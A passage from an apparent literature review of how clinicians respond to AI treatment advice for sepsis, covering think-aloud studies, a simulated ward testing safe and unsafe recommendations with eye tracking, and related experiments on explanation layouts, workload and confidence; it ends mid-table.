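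Thinking aloud also adds load. Choi and Arguello (2026), in *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, asked 44 university employees how thinking aloud had affected them during a 30-minute online research task. Eight said it divided their attention and seven said it slowed them down, but six said it made them more aware of their own thinking and five said it made them more deliberate. The study had no silent group for comparison, so these are only the participants' impressions. Hertzum, in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, combined 29 studies and found that tasks took longer when people talked during them than when they talked afterward.

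Talking probably adds more load to some explanations than to others, which matters when comparing them. A clinician can read a written recommendation aloud, but describing a bar chart means turning a picture into words, which Choi and Arguello class as a more demanding kind of verbalization. A think-aloud study could therefore make charts seem harder to use than they would be in silence.

### Four displays, four patients

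The most detailed think-aloud study of RL treatment advice is by Sivaraman and colleagues (2023). The 24 participants worked in intensive care at one US hospital system. Fifteen were attending (senior) physicians, three were physicians in specialist training, and six were advanced practice providers, who are not physicians but make treatment decisions. Each treated four patients during a video call, choosing whether to increase, reduce or maintain the fluid and the vasopressor.

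The researchers had retrained the AI Clinician on 18,143 patients from a newer version of its database. They called it "Sepsis-AI" so that participants would not connect it with the published debate. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, though the order of the patients was random:

1. No AI.
2. A written recommendation.
3. The recommendation with a feature importance chart.
4. The recommendation with a chart of five ranked alternatives.

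After each decision, participants answered questions on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the AI | Feature chart against text alone | 0.83 points higher (p = 0.018) |
| AI's felt effect on confidence | Feature chart against text alone | 1.08 points higher (p < 0.001) |
| Confidence in own decision | All four displays | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |
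| Difficulty of the case | Ranked alternatives against no AI | 1.08 points higher (p = 0.003) |
| Full agreement with the AI | With AI against without | About 42% against 33% |

The paper's introduction overstates the result for clinicians' confidence in their own decisions, and the fixed order of the displays makes even the clearer results less certain. The researchers chose this order to reduce the burden on participants and let them get used to the interface gradually. But the written recommendation was always a clinician's first experience of the AI and the feature chart always came second, so some of the 1.08-point gain may have come from familiarity. The ranked alternatives always came with the last patient, who may have seemed harder partly because the clinician was tired from deciding and talking.

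The agreement figures are even weaker evidence. Each display accounts for only 24 decisions, so the difference between 42% and 33% is two decisions, ten versus eight. For two of the four patients, the AI recommended what most attending physicians chose without its advice, so a clinician could agree with the AI in those cases without being influenced by it.

Agreement with the attending physicians' majority choice fell from 63% without AI to 50% with it, but the drop was not statistically significant and is weak evidence that the advice drew clinicians away from usual practice. The researchers defined the majority choice from the attending physicians' own decisions without AI, then counted those same decisions toward the 63%, which was bound to raise it.

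### Ignore, negotiate, consider, rely

Since the displays made so little difference to the choices, Sivaraman and colleagues went through the transcripts to see how each person had used the advice, and found four patterns.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Rejected both a vasopressor and a small dose of fluid for a patient with high blood sugar, reasoning that she was losing a lot of fluid in her urine. |
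| Negotiate | 12 | Thought the recommended vasopressor dose reasonable, but would give fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if it didn't work. |
| Consider | 3 | Followed the AI for a patient they felt ambivalent about, and dismissed its norepinephrine dose for another. |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted the top-ranked option after taking its score to mean that patients had done better on it. |

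(The paper calls the last group "rely" in its introduction and "trust" in its results.)

The AI had no visible influence on 45 of the 72 decisions that clinicians made with it, including half of the negotiators' decisions. The negotiators still found it the most useful, rating it 4.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.8 for everyone else. Experience did not seem to explain the patterns, and both clinicians who relied on the AI were attending physicians. But each clinician made only three decisions with the AI, so seeing different patients could easily have put a clinician in a different group.

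The advice sometimes affected clinicians without changing their decisions. One clinician kept to a plan to give fluid but said that advice to start a vasopressor "made me question more than I would've". A confidence rating might capture this doubt, but a measure of concordance would record only that the clinician had rejected the advice.

The example of relying on the AI is worrying for a different reason, which is that the clinician misunderstood the score in the chart. The score was the AI's estimate of a treatment's value, and such estimates are prone to confounding. The clinician found it convincing because they took it as a record of what had happened to patients, saying "The data looked pretty good".

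Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate use, because these clinicians saw several plausible plans and could overrule parts of the advice for reasons specific to the patient. Overruling part of the advice is sensible when the parts are independent, but fluid and vasopressor decisions often aren't. For the 76-year-old woman, a clinician who accepted the AI's advice to leave the fluid unchanged but rejected the extra vasopressor would leave her low blood pressure untreated. The study describes how clinicians used the advice, but it had no expert ratings to show whether the resulting plans were good.

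Some of the resistance came from the design of the RL model, and no explanation could have removed it. In many of the four-hour periods in the records, patients received very little fluid, so one of the AI Clinician's dose levels was only 75 ml over four hours, which one participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". Several clinicians were also unwilling to commit to a risky treatment for four hours when they would normally check its effect within one or two. Eleven wanted more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or a leg-raise test of whether more fluid is likely to help.

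### Is a harder decision a worse one?

Ranked alternatives would be the worst display if judged by how hard the cases felt. Case difficulty is not the same as workload, and the study did not use the NASA-TLX, but the researchers suggest that the extra mental effort of using explanations made the cases seem harder. They think the charts led clinicians to consider more factors, especially when the advice conflicted with their own judgment.

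Some of that effort was wasted and counts as extraneous load. One physician had assumed that a recommendation depended on central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, but the feature chart listed blood urea nitrogen, which mainly reflects kidney function. The physician described trying to guess where the advice came from and spending "a little bit more mental energy" on it. Another asked why low urea nitrogen would favor fluid over a vasopressor. The chart didn't explain this because it showed only how the model had grouped patients. The second physician rejected the advice, but the chart was a poor reason to do so, whether or not the advice was sound, because it didn't address the treatment.

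*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a later study, includes a better example of useful effort. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 25 critical care physicians in specialist training to think aloud about four complex sepsis cases. Like the model in the 2026 randomized experiment, the study's tool was not an RL system and drew on the 100 most similar past patients, but it showed more kinds of facts about them.

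One display flagged that Deborah Walker, the woman with pneumonia from the randomized experiment, had a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluid. But according to her notes, a recent heart scan had found no current valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag spent extra time looking for other signs of heart trouble and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians who treated her without AI gave more than a liter. Nobody knows whether more fluid was the better choice, but the physicians spent the extra time on a question about her heart that a careful doctor would want to settle.

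Lower effort can be just as ambiguous. In the 2023 study, one physician who already agreed with the AI's general plan was happy to let it set the amount of fluid, because that meant "one less decision that I have to tax myself" with. This relieved the physician of a burden if the dose was right, but it also removed a check that was needed if the dose was wrong.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers might adjust how prominent and complex the advice is according to the clinician's confidence or degree of disagreement with the AI. But a confident clinician who disagrees may have missed something, and an explanation is most needed then, even though showing less would save effort. A better reason to shorten an explanation is that it contains nothing the clinician could use to tell who is right.

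### What changes a physician's plan

The reasoning-cues study was designed to separate the effects of different kinds of information. The researchers first followed six care teams on their morning rounds to learn which decisions doctors found uncertain. They then built seven displays from eight kinds of information, including risk scores, unusual features of the case, how often other clinicians had chosen a treatment, and a direct recommendation. Each of the 25 physicians considered four patients, three with a different display each and one without AI.

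Simply mentioning a treatment had one of the clearest effects. Richard Sullivan, a man in his seventies, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid. All the AI displays for his case mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid. Twelve of the 19 physicians who saw a display considered diuretics, and nine gave them. Of the six who saw no AI, only one considered them. The comparison group is tiny, but the result suggests that a list of alternatives can remind physicians of a good option, and could just as easily lead them to consider a bad one.

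By contrast, the researchers saw no influence from a list of the patient's most typical features, meaning those that best matched the similar patients. Much the same kind of explanation did not change doctors' doses in Nagendran and colleagues' randomized experiment. Together, the two results are a good reason to stop using this kind of explanation. Physicians already know what is typical, and they paid more attention to what was odd about a case.

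Seeing what other clinicians had done could make physicians doubt a plan. One wanted to stop fluid and give a diuretic, then saw that "pretty much nobody did that" and looked for other ways to deal with the excess fluid. Such doubt might prevent a mistake or discourage a good treatment that few doctors had tried. In the 2023 study, the ranked alternatives were colored by how often clinicians had used them, and some participants feared this would lead novices to copy common errors.

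Other displays reassured physicians, sometimes without good reason. When the tool found no significant difference in mortality between vasopressor options for Deborah Walker, one physician concluded that "you could have done anything here". But the tool was comparing small groups. Suppose 10 of the 100 similar patients received one treatment and two of them died, while 36 of the other 90 died. Mortality would be 20% against 40%, but the difference would not be statistically significant. A physician could easily read "no significant difference" as "it doesn't matter" and feel more confident in a choice that might double the patient's risk of death.

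The researchers did not measure confidence or workload in this study, and they present its eleven patterns of influence as ideas to test in future experiments.

### When past patients confuse

For complex cases, the physicians in the reasoning-cues study most wanted concrete statistics on relevant patients, which one of them called "true data". But information about past patients can also mislead, as Anjara and colleagues found when they tested their tool for predicting whether lung cancer would return after treatment. The tool did not use RL or recommend anything.

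Ten oncologists at a hospital in Madrid first saw only a prediction, such as a 61% risk of relapse. They then saw an explanation that showed a few "influential" past patients and their characteristics. Seven said this explanation confused or misled them, and five found the system overwhelming. Only three understood how the examples worked. Several thought the prediction came from the two or three patients on the screen, although the developers had used more than 1,000. One oncologist rejected a prediction because the example patient had received a different type of surgery.

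Reading and thinking aloud in English may have made the confusion worse, since it was not the main working language of most of the oncologists. But the misunderstanding about the number of patients is so specific that language is unlikely to be the only cause. This misunderstanding suggests that an RL system should give totals for all the similar patients instead of describing two or three individuals, because individual descriptions encourage clinicians to look for differences that may not matter.

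The oncologists who felt overwhelmed also said that information was missing. They wanted to know which characteristics mattered most, and several participants asked how the risk would change with a different treatment. The developers could have learned from a workload score that the display was too demanding, but not that it lacked the information the doctors most wanted.

### What clinicians say would persuade them

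Several participants in the 2023 study said their trust in the AI would depend on what they had read about it before using it. One said a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* showing better outcomes would make it "kind of useful". Two suggested a randomized trial. Two others would have accepted evidence that patients did better when doctors accepted the advice, but that comparison has the same flaw as the AI Clinician's original evidence, because doctors may accept advice more readily for patients who are less sick. Another imagined being convinced by a system that matched their own decisions 95% of the time. Such a system might save a doctor from being woken at night, but agreeing with the doctor's decisions would not show that it could improve on them.

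Staff in London were similarly cautious about the AI Clinician itself. In *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) report interviews with nine intensive care doctors and nurses, although they give the number as eight in their methods section. Some thought aloud about the treatment of a 45-year-old woman at four, seven and ten hours. Each time, the RL system recommended more fluid and much less vasopressor than she had received.

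A junior nurse objected that more fluid could overload the patient, who was producing little urine. A senior nurse could not see why the AI would continue a small dose of vasopressor after the patient's blood pressure had reached its target. Both found reasonable grounds in the patient's data for questioning the advice. The study's participants wanted a clear rationale for the AI's results. In these cases, the rationale would have had to address urine output and the blood pressure target.

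A first-year doctor said that on a night shift they would follow the AI only if its advice was sensible and agreed with their own view, and even then they would prefer a second opinion from a colleague. Following the AI only when it agrees protects patients from strange recommendations, but the AI could then never correct the doctor's mistakes and could only make the doctor more confident, including when both were wrong.

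Clinicians seem to worry less about explanations when the AI only raises an alarm. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate, but does not use RL or recommend treatment. The researchers showed them correct alerts with explanations from two methods, which differed in the causes they listed or the order of importance. These differences did not much concern participants as long as the alert was accurate. Half thought explanations could relieve cognitive overload or prompt safety checks, but three warned that ambiguous ones could be confusing.

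This tolerance should not extend to treatment advice. Every alert in the exercise was correct, so the study could not show whether a plausible explanation would make a false alert more convincing. A nurse who receives an alert for the wrong reason will also still examine the patient, whereas a recommended dose is already a treatment decision, and a hospital can't find out within eight hours whether it was right. One senior doctor in the study trusted the tool to list which patients to see first, but not to "tell me what dose of drug to use".

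## Simulated wards and eye tracking

Clinicians in the interview studies said they would reject advice that made no sense for the patient. Between July and October 2022, researchers at Imperial College London tested whether physicians do this. In a mock intensive care room, they showed physicians dangerous doses on a screen and recorded what the physicians prescribed and where they looked. The researchers published the treatment decisions in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* and the gaze data in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*.

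### One room, six patients

Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, as if on a ward round. A mannequin stood in for every patient, and the physician could examine it. The room also had a vital signs monitor, a paper chart of observations and blood results, a handover note and a large screen for the AI. A researcher played the bedside nurse and gave only standardized answers. The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses and a backpack holding the laptop that recorded the data.

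The steps were the same for each patient:

1. The physician assessed the patient.
2. The physician chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves).
3. The screen showed the AI's doses and four explanations: the difference in Q-value, the predicted change in mortality, the five most important measurements, and the three most influential past patients.
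4. The physician said how far they agreed with the AI, then answered the questions in step 2 again.
5. The physician said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The last question separates doses that a physician merely disagrees with from doses they consider dangerous.

The researchers wrote a safe and an unsafe recommendation for each patient, and told the physicians only afterward that no AI was involved. They took their definition of unsafe doses from *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), an earlier case study of the AI Clinician. In the table, the first number is fluid in ml an hour and the second is vasopressor in mcg/kg/min.

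| Patient | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 50, pneumonia | 900 and 0 | 40 and 0 |
| Woman, 84, urinary infection | 70 and 0.09 | 5 and 0.75 |
| Woman, 42, COVID-19 and a new fever | 50 and 0.04 | 100 and 0.54 |
| Man, 63, perforated bowel | 236 and 0.38 | 20 and 0 |
| Woman, 33, infected, leaking heart valves | 30 and 0.02 | 278 and 0.47 |
| Man, 29, suspected flesh-eating infection | 0 and 0.19 | 377 and 0.02 |

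Each of the 38 physicians received safe advice for four patients and unsafe advice for two, for a total of 228 trials, 76 of them with unsafe advice. The first patient always came with safe advice so that physicians would start with some trust in the system.

### How much unsafe advice got through

Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations (63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (44 of 152). They could tell the two apart, but they would have let 13 unsafe ones through.

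The abstract reports a more reassuring result, that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice. This figure is a share of trials, not clinicians, and it also counts about seven trials in which the physician asked for senior help but did not stop the advice. The abstract compares it with 29% for safe advice, which excludes requests for help. Physicians asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations, so including those requests would put the figure for safe advice between 36% and 65%.

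Counting a request for help as a rejection also assumes that the senior colleague would have caught the error. The researchers consider this very likely, and they may be right. But physicians wanted help in 40% of trials before they saw any advice, so some of these requests probably had nothing to do with the AI's dose. Help can also be slow to arrive, and Micocci and colleagues note that fewer staff are available at night.

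It is harder to say whether physicians were wrong to stop 29% of the safe advice. Some may have had a good reason to refuse 900 ml of fluid an hour for a breathless man with pneumonia, even though the researchers thought it reasonable. Stopping advice also had no consequences for physicians in the simulation, whereas on a ward it would take time, most of it spent on sound advice. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and physicians stopped safe and unsafe advice at the same rates as in the simulation, they would stop about eight unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones. They would probably tire of this and let more through, including some unsafe ones. A third of the advice in the simulation was unsafe, which may have kept physicians unusually alert.

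### Stopping a dose but moving toward it

Physicians can refuse to let a machine give a dose and still be influenced by its advice. They changed their own vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. But they changed their fluid dose less after unsafe advice (40 ml an hour) than after safe advice (80 ml an hour).

The researchers point out that unsafe doses were further from what physicians would normally give, so the vasopressor dose could change more even though the weight of advice did not differ significantly. If a physician had planned to give the woman with leaking heart valves 0.02 mcg/kg/min and raised it by 0.08, she would receive five times the planned dose, even if the physician had firmly rejected the AI's recommendation of 0.47.

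It is somewhat reassuring that the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion. For the 84-year-old woman, the unsafe advice visibly changed the doses of the group as a whole, but apparently not those of physicians who wanted no help. The researchers do not report how many of the final doses were unsafe, which would be the most direct measure of harm.

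Physicians also disagreed widely before they saw any advice. Among the 19 with usable gaze data, the first fluid dose differed from the group's mean for that patient by an average of 217 ml an hour. This variation is much larger than the effect of the AI and shows why the researchers labeled only extreme doses as unsafe.

### Second opinions and missing confidence ratings

Unsafe advice increased physicians' requests for help from 40% of trials before the advice to 57% after it (p = 0.016). Requests fell to 36% after safe advice, but this change was not significant.

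Seniority made a much bigger difference. Physicians with less than five years of intensive care experience asked for help 70% of the time and more experienced ones 28% of the time.

| Response to unsafe advice | Junior physicians | Senior physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped it | 79% | 83% |
| Stopped it or asked for help | 94% | 91% |

Neither difference in the table is significant. (The figures in the first row cannot average to the overall 83%, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.) Junior physicians therefore seem to have been about as safe as senior ones, provided that they could get help when they asked for it. The researchers suggest that hospitals might allow junior physicians to use some tools only if senior advice is available. A workload questionnaire could easily miss the extra work this creates for senior colleagues, because a junior physician who hands over a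 difficult decision may report less effort, while the colleague who takes it on is not surveyed.

The confidence ratings should be the most relevant result. The trial's registration, which Syfrah (2022) reproduces, lists physicians' confidence in their decisions as a secondary outcome, but neither article reports the ratings, and none of the eight appendices listed with the safety article is about them.

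Requests for help are the closest substitute for confidence ratings. They suggest that physicians became less sure when the advice was dangerous. A hospital would want that if the physicians were doubting the AI, but some may have been doubting their own good dose. Ratings could also show whether physicians who let unsafe advice through were as confident as those who stopped it. This would be useful to know for the six or so trials in which the physician neither stopped the unsafe advice nor asked for help.

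### A nurse who argues back

For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made three scripted attempts to challenge the physician's decision about whether to stop the dose. If the physician wanted to stop it, the nurse asked, "But hasn't this AI seen thousands more patients than we have?" The nurse also argued that the hospital should make use of new technology and that the family might complain if staff overruled the AI. If the physician was willing to allow the dose, the nurse made similar arguments against the AI.

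Physicians kept their original decision in 95% of the 38 challenges. Two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping an unsafe recommendation to accepting it. With so few challenges, the true rate of switching could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

None of the nurse's arguments was about the patient. A real nurse who had been at the bedside all night could give clinical reasons, and might be more persuasive for or against the AI. The researchers think a short briefing on the technology's benefits, limits and legal position could have prevented both changes of mind. They didn't test this, but it would be easy to try. The result also matters for research on explanations, because physicians are rarely alone when they read a recommendation, and a colleague's opinion of the AI may influence them more than the chart shown with the recommendation.

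### Where physicians looked

The eye tracker produced usable data for only 19 of the 38 physicians. These were 13 of the 17 junior physicians and 6 of the 21 senior ones, so the gaze results are mostly about physicians early in their careers. This imbalance suggests that the missing data biased the sample, although the researchers saw no evidence that it did.

These physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe advice (p = 0.002). They did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin. The researchers conclude that physicians showed no outward sign of going back to the patient's data to find out what was wrong with the advice.

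But the physicians had just examined the patient and chosen a dose. A physician who has chosen 0.09 mcg/kg/min of vasopressor doesn't need to reread the chart to see that 0.75 is far too much. They might have reread it if the error had been subtler.

Attention to the explanations rose less clearly, from an average of 75 fixations with safe advice to 94 with unsafe advice. The researchers attribute the extra attention to the AI screen almost entirely to the recommendation itself, which may overstate its share. If 75 and 94 are averages for each explanation, as they appear to be, the four explanations together account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or nearly a third. The study did not find that physicians turned to explanations when the advice was dangerous, but it is weak evidence that they didn't, because the researchers calculated that the sample was too small to detect a difference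 reliably.

### More looking, less liking

After the experiment, physicians rated the explanations in general at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but they rated one type, the three influential past patients, at only 1.4. Yet they looked at this type the most relative to its size, about 6.1 times as much as chance would predict, followed by predicted mortality (5.3), the difference in Q-value (4.2) and feature importance (3.3).

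The most likely reason is that the explanation using past patients contained more text, whereas feature importance was mainly a chart. The researchers acknowledge this problem. Long looks at an explanation that physicians found unhelpful may reflect only extraneous load. The oncologists in Madrid also found individual past patients confusing, which fits with the low rating.

Across all four types of explanation, the researchers found no correlation between how useful physicians rated an explanation and how much they looked at it. They take this as further evidence that self-reports are a poor way to evaluate explanations. It could equally mean that gaze is a poor measure of usefulness, since a physician may get everything they need from a clear chart in one glance. The number of fixations was also not strongly related to how far physicians moved toward the AI's dose.

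Blink rate and gaze, both used as measures of attention, rank the paper chart and the AI screen in opposite orders. The researchers treat a low blink rate as a sign of concentration, which would mean physicians concentrated most on the paper chart (6.1 blinks a minute) and least on the AI screen (19.9). But after adjusting for size, physicians looked at the AI screen 6.5 times as much as expected by chance and at the chart only 1.6 times. Small print on a paper chart may suppress blinking more than large text on a television, regardless of how hard the reader is concentrating.

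### Explanations that could not expose the error

The most serious weakness is that each patient's explanations were identical for the safe and unsafe recommendations. A physician treating the 84-year-old woman saw the same four explanations whether the AI recommended 0.09 or 0.75 mcg/kg/min of vasopressor.

A good explanation should give the physician a reason to reject bad advice. These explanations contained nothing that could distinguish the dangerous dose from the safe one, so a physician who ignored them lost little.

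The researchers kept the explanations the same because changing them would have added another factor and required more participants. They suggest a better design with six groups, combining safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. The group with no explanation is essential because every physician in the simulation saw all four explanations at once, so nobody can tell whether explanations raised the 83%, lowered it or made no difference. Testing the four types separately would have taken at least ten groups.

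The researchers nevertheless question whether explanations can protect patients from bad advice, because they found no clear "rescue". They are right to do so, because developers often assume this protection without evidence. They also cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which explanations made people more likely to follow advice, whether the explanations were good or bad. But their own results cannot show that informative explanations fail.

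In contrast, a chest X-ray study of AI that doesn't recommend treatment found that explanations can help people check the evidence if the image contains something they can verify, as indicated by its title, *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. Dose advice is harder to check in this way because it depends on a forecast.

### Measuring load in a moving physician

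The researchers also used the eye data to estimate cognitive load, but their measures did not correlate significantly with the estimated difficulty of the six cases. Ayres and colleagues found that eye measures can usually detect differences in difficulty, but a physician walking around a room is much harder to measure than someone sitting at a computer. There were also only six cases, which may not have differed enough in difficulty.

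This failure makes it risky to compare explanations with the same kind of data. If a measure can't separate an easy patient from a hard one, similar readings for two displays are weak evidence about which is easier to use.

The researchers interpret the extra fixations on the AI screen during unsafe trials as a sign of higher mental load. If so, the extra load was useful, since physicians were paying more attention to advice that could have harmed the patient. The researchers recommend that future studies use the NASA-TLX, though they note that it is subjective. Physicians would need to complete it after each patient, because a single score at the end of the round would combine the effort of handling safe and unsafe advice.

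### What the mock ward left out

A simulation is as safe for testing bad advice as a written case, but it also lets physicians examine a patient and can include a colleague who interferes. This realism may change how physicians prescribe. *Clinical Evaluation Framework Using Behavioural & Visual Attention Read-Outs for Explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the gaze study, reported that the variability of doses differed between the simulation and the team's earlier vignette experiment. But the two experiments used different patients, so realism may not be the reason.

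The mock ward was still much calmer than a real one. Physicians were under no time pressure, and nobody called them away to another bed. Those with gaze data took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. A tired physician with several unstable patients might check the advice less carefully, or might rely more on the explanations because they have no time to reassess the patient.

Physicians also made only one decision for each patient, although RL is meant for sequences of decisions. If a physician gives half the recommended fluid, the patient's condition an hour later will reflect that choice, and the next recommendation should too. The simulation can't show whether physicians would keep rejecting bad advice if the system repeated it every hour, or eventually follow it. The researchers avoided repeated decisions because physicians' choices would have led to many different situations, with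 too few similar ones to compare.

The task was unusual because intensive care physicians normally set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the nurse to adjust the dose within a range. Staff whom Micocci and colleagues interviewed said that only experienced nurses may adjust vasopressors, under a consultant's control. A nurse could therefore often be the one reading an hourly recommendation at the bedside, but the simulation tested only physicians.

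The extreme doses probably matter most for judging explanations, because they left little for an explanation to add. An explanation can help or mislead clinicians more when a dose is only somewhat too high.

In the Imperial simulation, every physician saw AI advice for every patient, so the only record of unaided decisions is the doses they chose a few minutes before seeing it. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) describes another intensive care project, a pilot on when to take patients off breathing support, whose team plans to run simulations both with and without AI.

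## Experiments with other clinical AI that measured load and confidence

None of the sepsis experiments described so far used the NASA-TLX, and only one reported how confident clinicians were in their own decisions. Researchers studying other kinds of clinical AI have measured load and confidence more directly. Most of these systems diagnose a disease or predict an outcome, so there is a right answer, such as a biopsy result that shows whether a mole is cancerous. Researchers can then check whether clinicians are more confident when they are right, which they can't do for most sepsis doses. Only one of the experiments below used an RL system, and its participants were not clinicians.

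### The same evidence in four layouts

Layout alone can change how much effort an explanation takes. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung conditions that are easy to confuse, such as early cancer, tuberculosis and inflammation. The doctors had up to 90 seconds to read a patient's records. A conversational AI then suggested a diagnosis and explained it with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table, or a passage of text with the key evidence highlighted. The doctors then chose one of three diagnoses.

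The layouts organized the evidence differently without adding any, so any difference in workload between them should be extraneous load. Each doctor diagnosed 40 patients in eight blocks of five, using each layout for one block with a reliable AI and one block with an AI that made more mistakes. The order of the blocks varied between doctors, so practice and tiredness should not have favored any layout. The doctors filled in the NASA-TLX and a trust questionnaire after each block.

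| Layout | NASA-TLX | Trust (out of 5) | Correct diagnoses | Time with reliable AI | Time with less reliable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.87 | 4.05 | 97.3% | 79 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Table | 7.34 | 3.02 | 96.8% | 85 seconds | 91 seconds |
| Highlighted text | 7.92 | 4.17 | 96.4% | 87 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Flowchart | 8.35 | 3.53 | 95.5% | 99 seconds | 113 seconds |

The decision tree had a significantly lower workload score than each of the other layouts. Chu and colleagues do not state the range of the scores, which look too low for the usual 0 to 100 scale. But the gap between the decision tree and the flowchart is about one standard deviation of either layout's scores, so it is not trivial.

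Accuracy did not differ significantly between layouts. The doctors made 220 diagnoses with each layout, and they got only four more right with the best one than with the worst. Nearly all of them were almost always right, so a good layout could do little to improve accuracy, as the researchers acknowledge.

When the AI was less reliable, doctors took 28 seconds longer to decide with the decision tree but only six seconds longer with the table. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors spent the extra time checking the AI's advice. If so, the decision tree was a good layout, since it was quick to read when the AI was reliable and prompted doctors to slow down when it wasn't. But the doctors may instead have struggled to find which branch was wrong. The workload scores don't show which explanation is right, because the AI's reliability had no significant effect on them.

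The doctors seem to have caught most of the AI's mistakes. They were right 95.5% of the time with the less reliable AI. If each of those blocks of five contained at least one wrong suggestion, a doctor who always followed the AI would have scored at most 80%.

Highlighted text was the most trusted layout, although the researchers had predicted it would be the least trusted. Eight of the 22 doctors preferred it, compared with five for the decision tree. Those who liked it said that it was familiar and kept the patient's full story. A hospital that went by doctors' preferences would therefore choose highlighted text, even though the decision tree had the lowest measured workload. Neither layout had a clear advantage in accuracy.

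### Adding information instead of rearranging it

In the breast cancer experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 US professionals, about 60% of them radiologists, classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images alone, then ten in each of four rounds with an AI that showed more information each round. The first AI round showed only a diagnosis. The second added the probability of each diagnosis, the third added an outline of the suspected tumor, and the fourth marked which parts of the outline were more and less certain.

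The extra information had little effect on mental demand, which stayed within 0.18 points (on a five-point scale) of its level in the first AI round. Stress was 0.39 points higher in the round that introduced the outline (p = 0.015), but not significantly higher in the next round, which showed even more information. The researchers made six such comparisons, so there was roughly a one in four chance that at least one would reach significance by luck. Everyone also went through the rounds in the same order, so tiredness could have added to the stress.

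According to the paper's abstract, high displayed certainty substantially increased trust and led to overreliance, but the detailed results do not support the claim about trust. Trust was only 0.10 points higher when the AI gave a probability of 90% or more than when it gave no probability, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.169). Low certainty had a clearer effect, reducing trust by 0.16 points (p = 0.023).

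The claim about overreliance is also doubtful. In the published figures, accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when the AI's certainty was high (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points when it was low (p = 0.675). It is odd that chance could easily explain the much larger fall but not the smaller one, because the two estimates are about equally precise for every other outcome. Two of the figures were probably swapped. If the p-values were swapped, the professionals did significantly worse when the AI's certainty was low, which would not be overreliance.

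Even if the figures are right, overreliance is a strange explanation for lower accuracy in this experiment. The AI's overall accuracy was 81%, while professionals who saw its diagnosis without a probability were right about 74% of the time. Accepting every AI diagnosis would probably have improved their results, unless the AI was unusually inaccurate on the images for which it gave the highest probabilities. The researchers could have tested for overreliance directly by reporting how often participants agreed with wrong diagnoses.

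Additional information reduced load much more clearly in an experiment with a non-medical RL system. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), researchers showed 70 members of the public a virtual robot trying to make coffee in a game-like kitchen. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object, so the robot failed or worked inefficiently. Participants had to work out what had changed.

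The 33 people in the control group saw a video and four snapshots of the robot at work. The other 37 also saw, beside each snapshot, a picture of what the kitchen would have had to look like for the robot to take the right action.

These pictures came from a world model, the part of some RL systems that predicts what will happen next after a given action. The researchers trained a second model on the same records in reverse order to predict what had come before. Given the action a person wanted and the result it would have produced, this reverse model worked backward to a situation in which the robot would have chosen that action. An equivalent explanation for the 76-year-old woman might be that the system would have recommended fluid if her lactate had been higher and she had received less fluid.

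People who saw the pictures identified the cause of the failure 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the control group and about 6% for random guessing. They also reported significantly lower workload on the raw NASA-TLX (p < 0.001). Both groups took about as long per scenario (3.55 minutes with the pictures and 3.68 without), so decision time alone would not have shown the difference in load.

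This result is impressive, but the task suited the explanation unusually well. The researchers deliberately trained each robot in a kitchen that never changed, so the pictures of what it expected roughly showed the original kitchen, and participants could look for differences between the two images. A physician has no comparable picture of how the patient should have been. Participants who could see the answer probably also felt more successful, which lowers the NASA-TLX score through its performance scale.

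The pictures also increased trust in the robot (p = 0.034), even though it had performed badly in all four scenarios, perhaps because people felt they could now predict when it would fail. In a hospital, however, a clinician who has learned why a system fails should trust it less in situations where it is likely to fail, and a general trust questionnaire would not show whether that had happened.

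### Surer on average, but not always better

A small rise in average confidence can hide large differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. The clinicians did this first alone, then with an AI's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between rounds. The explanation matched parts of the image to parts of scans from the AI's training data, on the principle that a fetus that looks like others at 30 weeks is probably about that age.

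| Measure | Alone | With AI estimate | With estimate and explanation |
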